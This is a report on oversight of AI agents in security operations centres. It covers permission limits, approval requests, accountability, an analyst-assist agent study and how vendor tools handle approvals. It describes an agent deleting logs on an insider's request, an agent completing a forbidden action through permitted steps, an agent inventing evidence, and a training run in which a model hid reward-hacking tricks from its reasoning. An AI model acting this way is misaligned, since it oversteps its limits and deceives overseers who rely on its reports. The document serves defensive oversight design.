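An analyst needs to know whether the agent is about to act or is waiting for her, so the interface should show the relevant row of the policy table beside each proposed action. For example, it could display "May isolate office laptops alone until 31 March. Limit five an hour, two used. Accountable: SOC manager." When the agent acts, its report should name the permission it used. If the permission changed overnight, the screen should make the morning shift confirm that they have seen the change. Otherwise, an analyst may wait for a request that the agent no longer has to send.

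A system outside the agent has to enforce the limits on what the agent may do. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. An insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own access permits this. Instructing the agent never to delete logs would be weak protection, since a language model can misread instructions or follow an attacker's. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise advises organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

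Ordinary software should instead check every structured order against the table before the order reaches a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking authorisation at each request, since an agent that checks only at start-up may keep using a permission after someone has withdrawn it. It also recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. An agent without a credential for isolating servers can't isolate one, however persuasive its reasoning. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own permissions.

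Checking orders one at a time can still miss their combined effect. An agent that is allowed to block single addresses but not to isolate a server could still isolate one by blocking every address it uses, one after another. This could happen without any plan to evade the rule, since each block may look reasonable on its own. The software should therefore also count actions against the same machine and treat a long enough series as an isolation.

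### Widening and withdrawing authority

Zeltser recommends starting an agent at Supervised and moving it up when its record supports the change. While people still approve each action, the SOC can build that record with little extra work by noting what the agent proposed, what the analyst decided, and which turned out to be right.

The length of the record needed depends on the action. With the illustrative figures above, the agent should isolate laptops alone only if fewer than about 27% of its proposals are wrong, and servers only if fewer than about 4% are. To be 95% confident that the agent meets these standards, a SOC would need ten correct proposals in a row for laptops and about eighty for servers. Most SOCs will rarely have to isolate a central server, so they may never collect eighty comparable cases, and the agent's permission for servers should not change. A flawless record with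 laptops would not justify changing it, because servers run different software and have different users.

Withdrawing authority should be easier than granting it. Only the accountable person should be able to raise the agent's level of authority, after reviewing the record, but any analyst on duty should be able to lower it immediately and explain later. The delay caused by a mistaken reduction is less serious than the possible loss of a server when an agent has too much authority. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends triggers that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

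A new model or a major update should also reopen the decision, as Zeltser points out, because the agent's authority was based on how the old version performed. SOCs that rent their models may find this frustrating, since vendors update them often. They can shorten the process by testing the new version on past incidents and then running it at the Supervised level for a few weeks. If a permission expires without a review, it should drop to the level below Conditional, so that the agent keeps working but asks for approval before acting.

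### Who answers for the agent

In guidance reprinted by New Business, the NCSC asks organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The people responsible should also be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Incentives matter because an analyst who expects trouble for interrupting an agent that proves to be right, but none for letting it run, will not intervene.

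The person accountable for an agent's action is often not the analyst on duty. If the agent wrongly isolates a laptop while acting within its limits, the analyst has made no decision, and the SOC manager who set those limits should be accountable. If the analyst approved the isolation of a server, she is accountable for her approval, but only to the extent that the interface gave her the facts and time to judge. Without this distinction, organisations will be tempted to keep an approval button mainly so that they can blame whoever presses it.

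Teams of agents make responsibility harder to trace. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an error that emerges from a chain of agents in which one plans, another retrieves information and a third acts. Each agent has a narrow task and its own log, and afterwards nobody can tell which one caused the error. In another example, some agents produce false outputs and others accept them as true. The agency recommends separating the agents' duties and giving each role clear boundaries.

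A SOC that divides containment among several agents should therefore explicitly assign one of them to check for side effects before an isolation, and show on the screen which one it is. Otherwise every agent may proceed as though another had checked. The agency also recommends letting several agents approve moderately risky actions by consensus, but if they all rely on the same false output, three approvals may be little more reliable than one. The person named in the table remains accountable, whichever agent does the checking.

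### Official guidance and the law

The joint guidance from Australia and its partners, which the NCSC helped to write, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and require human approval for actions where an error would be serious, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the NCSC's subsequent interim advice to 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to work out first how much autonomy an agent needs, to name the individuals or groups responsible for it, and to be able to halt it immediately. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, before letting agents work at night.

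Both documents cover agents in general, but the NCSC addressed cyber defence specifically in a September 2026 post by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, in Chismon's framework, the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Predictability is a useful addition to the ratings above. Restarting a service may take little effort and be reversible, but if nobody knows what else will restart with it, the agent should ask an operator first.

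Unlike this guidance, the EU AI Act of 2024 is binding. It requires that people be able to understand the limits of a "high-risk" system, resist automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

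The date hardly matters for most cyber defence agents. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The word "solely" makes it unclear whether some agents are excluded. An agent that also shuts down a power station's pumps to prevent physical damage arguably does more than cybersecurity. An agent that evaluates employees' behaviour to find disloyal insiders arguably does too, since the Act has separate rules for monitoring workers.

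US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. The version issued in January 2023 expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover the agent on a military vehicle. That agent still operates under its commanders' orders and rules of engagement. In both settings, therefore, the organisation's own decisions about which tasks the agent may do alone usually limit it more than either text does.

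### The dispute over approval by default

The NCSC has taken both sides on whether people should keep approving defensive actions. It is building Cyber Shield, a national system of agents that find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, the agency envisages agents that defend against those weaknesses without necessarily needing human intervention. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* explains that attackers with AI can move at machine speed and can already do weeks of reconnaissance in minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that individual organisations would control their own agents, which would keep people in charge at that level.

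Supporters of autonomy can also question whether human approval always helps. Yaich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, with the clearest losses on decisions. This doesn't mean a SOC should remove the person, though, because nobody yet knows whether a person or an agent alone is better at isolating a server.

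Chismon argues for human approval in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. According to Martin, Chismon says attackers can automate freely because they can clearly see whether an exploit worked and lose little if it didn't. Defenders often can't tell whether an action worked, and they act on the live systems they are trying to protect, where a bad firewall rule can cause the same outage as an attack. He adds that some directors would see little difference between the two, except that the board can't phone an attacker to complain. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

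The joke's reasoning is weak because, although somebody must answer for each action, that person need not have approved it individually. A head of IT operations can answer for a limit she set last month, just as she answers for a backup that runs every night without her. Chismon's other point is stronger. An agent gains authority through its record, and if the SOC can't tell whether an isolation was right, it has no record to judge. This is a strong reason to keep requiring approval for actions whose results stay unclear. It is a weak reason to require approval for quarantining an email, because the recipient will soon complain about a mistake.

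The two sides also have different time frames in mind. Chismon calls safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem that will take research, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it as part of Cyber Shield. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability, and on that view better models alone will not settle the dispute. Faster rollback and clearer measures of success would do more to settle it, because they would limit the damage from mistakes and reveal them sooner.

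For now, human approval is the right default for any action that a SOC cannot quickly undo or that is missing from its table. Where the SOC can reverse an action in minutes and check the result, those who want the agent to wait for approval should have to show that the person catches enough mistakes to justify the delay.

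## Presenting an investigation so that an analyst can check it

A person who approves an agent's action catches mistakes only if she can check its investigation in the time she has. The same applies to ordinary triage, where the agent only writes a report and the analyst signs it off. If checking the report takes longer than investigating the alert herself, the agent hasn't saved her any time.

The agent stops saving time well before that point, because some reports fail the check and the analyst has to redo those investigations by hand. Suppose an investigation by hand takes 15 minutes and one report in five fails. Redoing the failed ones adds an average of 3 minutes per alert. If checking a report takes 5 minutes, the total is 8 minutes and the analyst saves almost half her time. If checking takes 12 minutes, the total is 15 and the agent saves her no time. She can also cut the time per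 alert by skipping the check, so a shorter time does not by itself show that the reports are good.

### What makes a report quick to check

The evidence for each claim should appear beside it. If the agent reports that the server the finance laptop contacted is on a threat list, the list entry and its date should be next to that sentence. If the entry is instead among thirty log extracts at the end of the report, the analyst has to work out which claim it supports.

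An analyst also needs to see the queries the agent ran, because the conclusion alone doesn't show what it searched. "No suspicious logins" could mean that it searched a month of records from every server, or ten minutes of records from one. In the university SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, one analyst noticed that a search had found nothing because the agent had looked in only one type of log. Another asked the agent to search a longer period.

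The agent's report should list the explanations the agent tested and rejected, and any it could not test. Without that list, an analyst has to repeat the tests or, if short of time, assume that the agent ran them.

The agent's report should follow the format the SOC already uses. An analyst who has read hundreds of reports in one layout knows where to find the device's owner and notices at once if that field is blank.

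### An agent built inside a university SOC

The university study, by Banstola, Irving and colleagues, is the most detailed account so far of analysts using such reports on real alerts. Two doctoral students joined the SOC as junior analysts and worked regular shifts during fourteen months of fieldwork. Most of their colleagues were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week. The two researchers found that analysts spent only a small part of a shift judging alerts and much of it copying values from one browser tab, pasting them into the next and waiting.

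A typical alert contained an outside internet address. The analyst looked up the address's reputation, searched the logs for the internal address that had contacted it, found out which machine held that internal address at the time, and then identified the machine's owner. Each lookup depended on the result of the one before.

The researchers built an agent, the Companion, to do these lookups and draft the report. It could call only a fixed set of read-only tools. It could search a log or fetch a ticket, but not close the ticket, disable an account or change anything on the network, so the only harm from a failed run was wasted time. The language model ran on a machine inside the SOC, so the names and addresses of students and staff stayed on the university's own network. The interface displayed every step and raw result as it arrived, and stored them all.

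The two researchers first used the Companion on their own tickets. For the last four months, starting on 29 April 2026, they offered it to colleagues whom the SOC's managers considered experienced. Use was voluntary, and at first analysts put only three tickets through the Companion in more than four weeks.

The analysts explained that they always attached screenshots of their sources to their own reports, whereas the Companion gave its results as text. The text was correct, but an analyst could not tell a real result from one the model had made up without running the lookup again, which one analyst insisted on doing.

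On 28 May the researchers added screenshots. Whenever the Companion looked something up, separate browser software opened the corresponding page and took a screenshot. The model handled only text, so it could not have forged the image. Analysts put another 105 tickets dated up to the end of July through the Companion and kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of them. Over the last four weeks that Banstola and colleagues charted, the Companion handled 48% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots made the analysis quicker to verify without changing it, although three earlier tickets are too few for a proper comparison, and the analysts were also getting used to the tool.

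Analysts could also edit the system prompt, the model's standing instructions on which lookups to try first, when to give up on a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. They kept several versions and switched between them. To measure how much of each draft analysts kept, Banstola and colleagues compared its wording with that of the report the analyst eventually filed. A score of 100% means the draft and the report use the same words, but a report written from scratch still scores about 50% because it mentions the same addresses and devices.

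| Instructions used | Tickets | Median reuse of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Original default** | 38 | 70% |
| **Revised default, with only the layout changed** | 15 | 94% |
| **Written by an analyst** | 55 | 98% |

The middle row suggests that layout alone matters a lot. But analysts chose which instructions to use and on which tickets, so part of the difference may be due to the analyst and the type of alert.

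### What the analysts kept and what they deleted

Analysts reused the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), filing 35 drafts word for word and 63 in part. They agreed with its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%).

The last figure overstates how often analysts accepted the recommendations, because on 38 of those 74 tickets the Companion had judged the alert harmless and there was no action to reject. Of the 70 alerts it rated uncertain or malicious, analysts deleted the recommended action from 34, nearly half. In most of these reports they left the investigation almost untouched and cut only the final sentences. They were far more willing to let the Companion gather evidence than to let it decide what to do.

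The analysts often knew something the Companion did not. It rated 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same detection rule, which looks for Cloudflare tunnels, a way to make a program on a private network reachable from outside. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students running their own projects, and the tunnels were common on this campus. None of the Companion's tools could provide that fact. A SOC could add it by showing the agent how earlier alerts from the same rule had turned out, provided somebody had properly checked a few of them.

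### How much time it saved

Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and the study's estimate of a 30–50% saving rests on them.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Remembered time by hand | Saving the analyst reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A2** | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| **A3** | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
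| **A5** | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

The figures for A2 and A3 are consistent with their own impressions. A5's figures could mean that the Companion saved a modest amount of time on complex tickets or that it added twelve minutes to routine ones. The manual times come from memory because the SOC had no record of when an analyst started work on an ordinary ticket. The times with the Companion were measured, but they include interruptions and so overstate the time spent working. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it, and may have picked the ones it handled well.

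The study had no control group, because the researchers did not want to disrupt the SOC. It covered a single university, and the researchers were evaluating a tool they had built themselves. A saving of around a third for keen users is plausible on this evidence, but a company with different alerts and less enthusiastic analysts could not count on it.

### Checking or merely accepting

High reuse is consistent with analysts carefully checking good reports, but also with analysts no longer reading them.

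Analysts changed a third of the verdicts and added their own screenshots to 51 tickets, which suggests that they were really checking the work. One analyst caught an invented web address, a specific tunnel address that the Companion had named as suspicious. It appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a genuine result, so the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from.

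Other figures are less reassuring. On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the Companion no message after the opening request. They deleted its stated uncertainty from 26 reports and never added an action that it had not recommended. Nearly all their changes made an alert look less serious. The analysts may well have been right each time, given what they knew about the campus, but no independent reviewer reinvestigated the tickets. If one of those 26 alerts was a real intrusion, the study would have counted the deletion as good judgement by the analyst.

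The setting probably encouraged caution too, because these were experienced analysts using an unofficial tool at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust may change once a SOC formally adopts such a system. By the last two weeks, A2 was already telling them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Analysts appear to have read the conclusions critically, but how closely they examined the evidence is unknown. A SOC could find out by having a second analyst redo a random sample of tickets without seeing the agent's report.

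A genuine screenshot may be used to support a claim it doesn't prove. In one ticket, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. The alert's background notes mentioned a malicious program that uses such sites and linked to a sample of it. The Companion looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the computer, although it had also written in its draft that it found no matching activity there. A screenshot of that lookup would have been authentic, but it would have proved only that the malware exists. Each piece of evidence therefore needs a label giving the device and time it concerns, and the analyst has to check whether it supports the sentence beside it.

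### Mistakes of omission

An analyst is less likely to notice that the agent has left out an important fact than that it has made a false claim, because she can check the claim but nothing on the screen makes her suspect the omission.

A 2025 study by Kramer and colleagues, which Banstola and colleagues summarise, used 18 analysts and 50 real incidents to test how well language models write incident summaries. Summaries that the model wrote alone often lacked critical details or contained errors. Those that analysts and the model wrote together could be easier to read and more consistent, and they took the analysts less effort. One likely reason is that an analyst who has worked on an incident knows what the summary should contain, unlike a manager who reads it the next day.

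Practitioners have begun to worry about omissions as well. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Seven were analysts, and the rest were security engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them. They proposed 15 uses for language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. False alarms have long been the main complaint in SOCs, but these participants described a growing fear that people who rely too much on the model will miss attacks.

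The researchers asked everyone to assess five listed risks, including over-reliance, which may have made it more prominent. The interviews, some from early 2025, also record people's beliefs about models that have since improved. Still, the concern fits the university data, where almost all of the analysts' corrections were towards "harmless".

Analysts may run less risk when they ask narrower questions. In the study mentioned earlier, *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 45 analysts' queries to GPT-4. The analysts worked for the security company eSentire in Ireland and Canada, according to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*. Ndichu and colleagues report that 31% of the queries were about understanding commands, 22% were about editing text, and 41% of the conversations were one-offs.

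An analyst who asks what a command does can compare the answer with the command part by part. If she asks for a clearer version of a paragraph she wrote, she knows what it should say. She lacks this advantage when an agent investigates a whole alert, because the agent chooses what to examine and she sees only what it brings back. The query logs are good evidence of what analysts wanted from a chatbot, but not of whether the answers were right or led to better decisions.

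Tests of models without analysts fill part of that gap. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models. The models investigated 25 incidents with ordinary forensic tools, answering 229 questions about them, and sorted 135 alerts into real attacks and false alarms. The incidents came from training exercises for junior analysts. Newer models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did much better than older ones, particularly on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. Both date from 2025, so the best current models probably do better.

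The original exercises contained leading questions. One asked which address was responsible for a port scan, revealing to the model that a scan had taken place. The team changed it to ask whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, from where. An analyst who asks an agent "how did the attacker get in?" makes the same mistake by assuming there was an attacker, and the agent may give a plausible account of a break-in that never happened.

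The test assumed that all the evidence was intact and accessible, which is not always the case in a working SOC. On 12 of the university's tickets, the Companion's lookups returned nothing, and analysts had to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic themselves. Benchmarks also don't measure how the tool changes an analyst's decisions. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) makes this criticism of evaluations of language-model assistants in general, which it says concentrate on the system's performance.

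### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation could help an analyst accept correct reports and reject wrong ones, or it could make her accept more of both. The number of reports she accepts does not show which has happened.

Suppose an agent sends 100 reports, of which 90 are right. Given only the verdicts, analysts accept 70 of the right reports and 4 of the wrong ones. When the designers add fluent explanations, analysts accept 88 of the right reports and 9 of the wrong ones. Total acceptance rises from 74 to 97, so the vendor can truthfully claim that analysts trust the agent more, but the SOC also accepts more than twice as many errors. Whether the explanations are worth adding depends on the kind of error, because five more harmless downloads wrongly called malicious would be a nuisance, while five missed intrusions could be a disaster.

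In the experiments with robots and vehicles that Barnes and colleagues describe, transparency helped operators reject bad plans, but explanations also kept people trusting robots that were sometimes wrong. Nobody has measured the balance between these effects in a SOC. The university study comes closest. It found that analysts used the Companion much more once they could see its sources, but it did not include planted errors to test whether the screenshots helped analysts find them.

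Ndichu and colleagues list a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, which they class with evidence from vendors and preprints. However, even a well-run trial comparing an assistant with no assistant cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the answers. To separate them, researchers would need to give both groups the same answers, some of them wrong, and give explanations to only one group.

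Until someone runs such a test on analysts, it is safer to use screen space for evidence than for argument. A paragraph explaining why the agent finds a server suspicious may persuade the analyst, but it gives them nothing to check. If the interface shows the server's entry in a threat list and the date it was added, the analyst may see that the entry is four years old, a detail the paragraph would have left out.

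### What written reasoning may leave out

A3 told Banstola and colleagues that trust in the Companion would increase if it showed "the pathway", meaning how it had reached its conclusion. Many agents can display something like this, because language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. However, this text may be an incomplete record of how the model decided.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Models in training sometimes learn to earn a high score by a trick instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the test without solving the problem. Google examined a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, signs of such tricks in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about them in its reasoning fell by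 61%. The share of tricks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning the tricks about as often as before.

The model was using more tricks but disclosing fewer of them in its reasoning, so a supervisor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it was becoming more honest.

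The run was small, was not part of any model that Google released, and did not involve security alerts, so its disclosure rate may not apply to an agent in a SOC. Written reasoning still has some value, because the model disclosed nearly two-thirds of its tricks at the end. An analyst who finds a bad step in the reasoning has good reason to reject the report, but finding none gives her much weaker reason to accept it.

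Models can also reach the right answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Jajodia and colleagues renamed the files in their exercises and removed company names because a familiar name might lead a model to recall a published solution. Similarly, an agent in a SOC might call a file malicious because it is already labelled that way in the alert's title, and then write a convincing analysis of the file.

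The analyst needs a record of the investigation that does not depend on the model's own account of what it did. Ordinary software should log each query with its time and result, and insert the evidence directly into the report. The model can choose which results to cite, but it should never retype them. Many models can now produce convincing images, so a screenshot is trustworthy only if the model could not have supplied it. The interface should let the analyst repeat any query with one click to check whether the result is the same.

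An analyst can also test the agent's reasoning. If the agent gives a threat-list entry as the main reason for its verdict, she can rerun the investigation without that entry. If the verdict and its likelihood stay the same, the entry probably had little effect, despite the agent's explanation. A single rerun is weak evidence because a language model's output varies between runs, and repeating every investigation would take more time than it saved. But a SOC can run this test on a sample of reports each month, and on any report that might lead it to disconnect something important.

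### Two reports on the same alert

The university published one of its alerts with the identifying details removed. On 6 July 2026, at 14:01 UTC, a device on the network contacted an address that matched the pattern of a Cloudflare tunnel. The alert's author could not confirm the cause and asked the SOC to check whether the activity was legitimate. The author added, as an example of abuse, that the attack group BlueAlpha uses such addresses to control malware.

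Everything in the two reports below beyond those facts is invented. The first is a poor one:

> The device is likely compromised. It connected to a Cloudflare tunnel, a technique that the threat actor BlueAlpha uses for command and control. I reviewed the available threat intelligence and network logs and found no other suspicious activity. I recommend isolating the device immediately.

The agent's summary reads well, and an analyst could file it in ten seconds, but to check it she would have to redo the whole investigation. She cannot tell whose device it is, which logs the agent searched or how far back it went. The name BlueAlpha came from the alert's background notes, and nothing connects the group with this device.

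The improved report is longer:

```
ALERT       Cloudflare tunnel from device 10.20.4.17
            6 July, 14:01 UTC
VERDICT     Very unlikely (5-20%) to be an intrusion
CONFIDENCE  Moderate. It would rise if the owner recognises
            the tunnel.
```

FOUND
1  The device is a student's own laptop.
      -> address record and registration (screenshots 1, 2)
2  It opened one tunnel, 14:01 to 14:38, and sent 3 MB.
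      -> query A, 1 result
3  The SOC closed all 14 earlier alerts of this kind as
   harmless. Owners confirmed 5 of them.
      -> list of tickets

RULED OUT
4  Other devices using the same tunnel address.
      -> query B, 0 results

NOT CHECKED
5  Programs on the laptop. It has no security sensor.
6  What the tunnel carried. The traffic is encrypted.

QUERIES
A  Network log, this device, 5 July 00:00 to 6 July 15:00
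B  Network log, all devices, 6 June to 6 July 15:00

NOTE        The alert mentions BlueAlpha as an example only.
            No evidence links the group to this device.
NEXT STEP   Ask the owner about the tunnel. Do not isolate.
```

An analyst could check this in a couple of minutes. She opens the two screenshots to confirm that the laptop belongs to a student, and sees from the queries that the agent searched a sensible period. Line 3 gives her the local knowledge that the Companion lacked and a warning that nobody confirmed nine of the fourteen earlier cases. She learns from line 5 that the agent had no means of looking for malware, so she knows not to treat the lack of a malware finding as evidence that there is none.

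Then she contacts the student. If he set up the tunnel for a class project, she can close the ticket and add a sixth confirmed case to the list. If he knows nothing about it, the verdict no longer holds, although lines 1 and 2 are still accurate. The agent can then attach the same evidence to a request to isolate his laptop.

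## Asking for approval, stopping and reversing actions during an incident

If the agent wrongly isolates a student's laptop, the harm is small and soon over. Suppose instead that the intruder on the finance laptop has reached the server that holds the payroll records. Under the company's policy, the agent needs a person's approval to isolate a central server. At 06:20 the analyst on duty receives this request:

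```
REQUEST 0117    06:20. Answer by 06:32.

For example, an agent might ask an operator to approve isolating the server PAY-SRV-01 until 08:20, while keeping its management link. The agent reports that an intruder is likely (55–80%) to be copying payroll records, with moderate confidence based on four items of evidence. About 1 GB of records leaves every 10 minutes while the agent waits. FIN-014 has already been isolated and its user's account disabled, so isolating the server too would leave nobody in payroll able to work. This would affect six staff and the 07:00 transfer to the bank. Reversing the isolation would take about an hour, and staff would have to resend the transfer by hand. The agent also offers the option of blocking the server's internet traffic, except to the bank. Payroll could then continue and the block could be reversed in seconds, but the intruder could still reach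 other servers. If the operator does not answer, the agent will phone the deputy at 06:32. If there is still no answer, it will block the traffic at 06:40.

[Approve]   [Change]   [Refuse]   [Need more time]
```

The "so far" line is needed because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the organisation never wanted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that it contains raw invoice rows.

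One study tested four versions of an approval request on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent doing office work, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| **The exact action as well** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
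| **The user's instructions and a full log as well** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| **The same facts, arranged around the consequence** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. Whether rearranging the information also helped is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

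Hossain and colleagues also recommend that the software show the action it will execute, not the agent's paraphrase of it, and check again if the details change after the review. If the agent adds a second server at 06:25, an approval given at 06:24 shouldn't cover it.

An agent can rank the options by score. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) calculates the score as 0.7 times how well an action contains the attack, minus 0.3 times its impact on the business. For a stolen finance account on a small synthetic network, isolating the workstation scored 0.599 and disabling the user scored 0.498. The analyst needs to see the containment and impact scores separately because she may disagree with the weights.

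The analyst also needs the "change" button, because if she could only refuse, records would keep leaving while the agent prepared another proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes software from the company LangChain that lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each action. At 06:26 the analyst changes the request to option A. The agent blocks the traffic, checks that records have stopped leaving, and reports back a minute later.

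### When nobody answers

A veto period is a middle option between waiting for approval and acting at once with a review afterwards. The agent announces the action and goes ahead after a fixed time unless somebody objects. This works only if somebody is watching, so a two-minute veto period at three in the morning may amount to review afterwards.

A request for prior approval also needs a default outcome if nobody answers in time. *Orchestration / HITL Approval*, an unsigned reference page on security controls, treats refusal as the safe outcome. That is sensible when an agent asks to spend money, since nothing happens if the request is refused. During an attack, however, the intruder carries on while the request is unanswered.

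An adapted version of the earlier rule for acting or asking can set what the agent does when nobody answers. If the agent isolates the machine, the average harm is (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability of an attack and C is the harm from a wrong isolation. If it doesn't, the average harm is p × D × T, where D is the harm an attack does per minute and T is the number of minutes until somebody can review the case.

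If p is 0.7, C is $200,000 and D is $500, acting costs $60,000 on average, and refusing costs $350 for every minute of waiting. Refusing is cheaper only if somebody will arrive within about 170 minutes. The right default for the same request may therefore be "refuse" on a weekday morning and "act" on a Saturday night.

If option A, a smaller action, stopped the loss equally well and cost only $10,000 when wrongly applied, then after nine minutes acting would be cheaper than waiting. The sample request therefore defaults to option A rather than full isolation. It also has the agent phone a deputy first, because the agent should try to reach a person before using the default.

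Some products have much longer time limits. Email actions awaiting approval in Microsoft Defender expire after a week, according to Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365*. Trend Micro also sets a seven-day limit in Trend Vision One, after which nobody can carry out the action. A week may be reasonable for tidying a mailbox, but it is far too long for stopping an intruder. CoreView's *Edit remediation settings* describes a switch that instead lets an action go ahead when its approval times out, for housekeeping such as dealing with inactive accounts.

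The log should also distinguish an expired request from a failed action. In *Action Center showing a lot of Failed status* (HathMH, 2022), an administrator new to the job found that almost all of Defender's automated actions were marked "failed". Another user suggested that the previous administrator had never approved them. That may not have been the reason, but a separate status such as "nobody answered" would have shown whether it was.

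### How Microsoft Defender asks and acts

Microsoft Defender uses both prior approval and review afterwards. Customers set an automation level for each group of devices, which determines whether ordinary clean-up work, such as removing a malicious file, needs approval. At "Full", Defender acts by itself. A 2020 post by Microsoft describes the "Semi" levels, which require approval for every action, for files outside temporary folders, or only for files in system folders. The default at the time was to require approval for every action. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that it would move customers who had opted into previews to Full (israelcohen, 2021, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*). Microsoft now recommends that level.

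Requests for approval appear on the "Pending" tab of a screen called the Action center, where an analyst approves or rejects them. The "History" tab lists completed actions, some of which she can undo. For email, Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* explains that actions need approval by default, but administrators can let certain ones run automatically.

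Automatic attack disruption is a separate feature that acts on attacks in progress without prior approval. According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from devices, accounts and email into one incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and contains it. It can block a device's communications, disable a user's account, or isolate a device for a limited time, though isolation is still in preview. The incident page shows a yellow banner when Defender has acted, and a diagram labels each contained device or account. The analyst can release them, and administrators can exempt particular users, devices and addresses beforehand.

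Microsoft says that it maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for these containment actions. This figure refers to precision, so at most about one detection in a hundred should be false. It does not measure how many attacks Defender misses or how much disruption a false detection causes. Wrongly disabling an intern's account, for example, is likely to be less disruptive than disabling the account of the only person who can run payroll.

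The automation settings can mislead administrators. One might choose Semi so that people approve actions, but Microsoft states that attack disruption works at that level without manual approval. To exempt a group of devices from attack disruption, the administrator has to select "no automated response", which Microsoft discourages. Conversely, Zeynep-2956 (2025), in *Issues with "Pending Actions" in Microsoft Defender XDR Despite Full Remediation Setting*, asked why some email deletions still awaited approval when every device was set to Full. A settings page should list each kind of action and show whether it requires approval.

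The assistant in Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XSIAM carries out actions for the analyst using it. According to the company's *Agentic Assistant security*, actions marked as sensitive never run automatically, and the assistant cannot exceed the analyst's permissions. The company's *Manage actions* gives isolating a device and revoking a user's access as examples of sensitive actions.

| | Defender attack disruption | Defender email clean-up | Cortex XSIAM assistant |
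|---|---|---|---|
| **Before acting** | Does not ask | Asks by default | Asks if the action is marked sensitive |
| **What the customer can change** | Which users, devices and addresses to exempt | Which actions run automatically | Which actions count as sensitive |
| **What the analyst sees** | Banner and diagram of contained assets | Pending request | Plan, steps and retrieved data |

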